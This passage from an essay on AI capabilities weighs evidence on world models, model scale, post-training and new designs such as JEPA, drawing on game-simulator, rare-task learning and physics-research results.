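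Software can avoid this when somebody turns the rules into an exact simulator. In *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) built one for FLUX, a game whose rules they had written in ordinary English. Agents trained by reinforcement learning inside the simulator won about 79% of their games. Language models playing from text won 11%, and their mistakes included making illegal moves and losing track of the game state.

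The comparison is unfair to the language models because only the other agents could practise and read the exact state. It shows that practice and a correct simulator help, but not that a different architecture is better. A fairer comparison would let a language model write the simulator and train a player in it. Current models might do well at this, since the coding agents that built Brainfuck generators did something similar.

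Alaswad and colleagues also argue that a world model trained only on observations may learn false causes, just as a driving model can learn that a dashboard light causes braking. This applies to JEPA too, because changing what the model predicts doesn't solve the problem. The training data also have to show what happens when somebody acts differently.

### Scale, later training and new designs at their best

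The best-controlled evidence for the effect of scale comes from Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with two artificial tasks at known frequencies. One task was to compare tokens by a hidden order, and the other was a form of clock arithmetic. Only the larger models learned the versions that appeared rarely, and they also solved examples held out of training.

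A simplified model in the paper explains why more data may not help a small network. Suppose a network has room for N features, which are patterns it can use to reduce its loss. It keeps those with the highest value of

utility = how often the task occurs × how much the feature helps with that task

Suppose a common task makes up 99% of the data and a rare one 1%. Within each task, the first feature has a utility of 1, the second 1/4, the third 1/9 and so on. Weighted by frequency, the rare task's first feature has a utility of 0.01, which falls between the common task's ninth feature (0.99/81, or 0.0122) and its tenth (0.0099). A network with room for nine features therefore uses them all for the common task, however long it trains, and only a network with room for at least ten starts to learn the rare one.

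A related effect appeared in training on real text. Between examples of the rare task, updates for everything else overwrote what a small model had learned about it. Larger models kept more of what they had learned, which is a plausible reason they might cope better with unusual patients or odd household requests. But Huang and colleagues note that showing a model more examples of a task may be more efficient than enlarging the model, and developers could have taught the rare tasks to the smaller models in later training.

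Two results weaken the case for relying on scale alone. On the star-graph puzzle, training models to write out their search extended their planning far more than adding parameters did. With InstructGPT, additional training after pretraining improved instruction-following more than a hundredfold increase in size did.

Both examples favour later training as the explanation for the gains, as do o1's success on rare tasks and the 2026 proofs. But later training builds on pre-training. In the chess experiments of *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, rewards rose faster during reinforcement learning in models that had seen more pre-training data. Scale and later training may therefore both contribute to the same gain.

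GPT-5.6 Sol's physics results are the strongest evidence against later training. The model answers 87.5% of expert questions but completes 7.1% of research projects, so its skill with definite answers has not carried over to sound judgement about its own work. Reliability over repeated runs has also risen more slowly than accuracy. Newer models have improved on the research projects, so the shortfall could still prove temporary.

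The best evidence for new designs comes from small, controlled experiments in which researchers changed the design but kept the number of parameters about the same. Changing the inputs and context produced Newtonian forces in the orbit model, models trained with multi-token prediction solved planning puzzles that ordinarily trained models could not, and separating memory from prediction lowered the loss for the same amount of computation.

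The achievements of large language models weaken the case for a new design. Systems from the era that LeCun calls a detour have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. No rival design has shown comparable breadth, and the advantage of separating memory from prediction is untested above 1.7 billion parameters. The rivals have also had far less money and computation, so their more limited results are weak evidence that they can't work. A useful next test would be to train a JEPA system and a token model on the same robot recordings with equal computation, then compare how often each makes mistakes, such as breaking eggs, in an unfamiliar kitchen.
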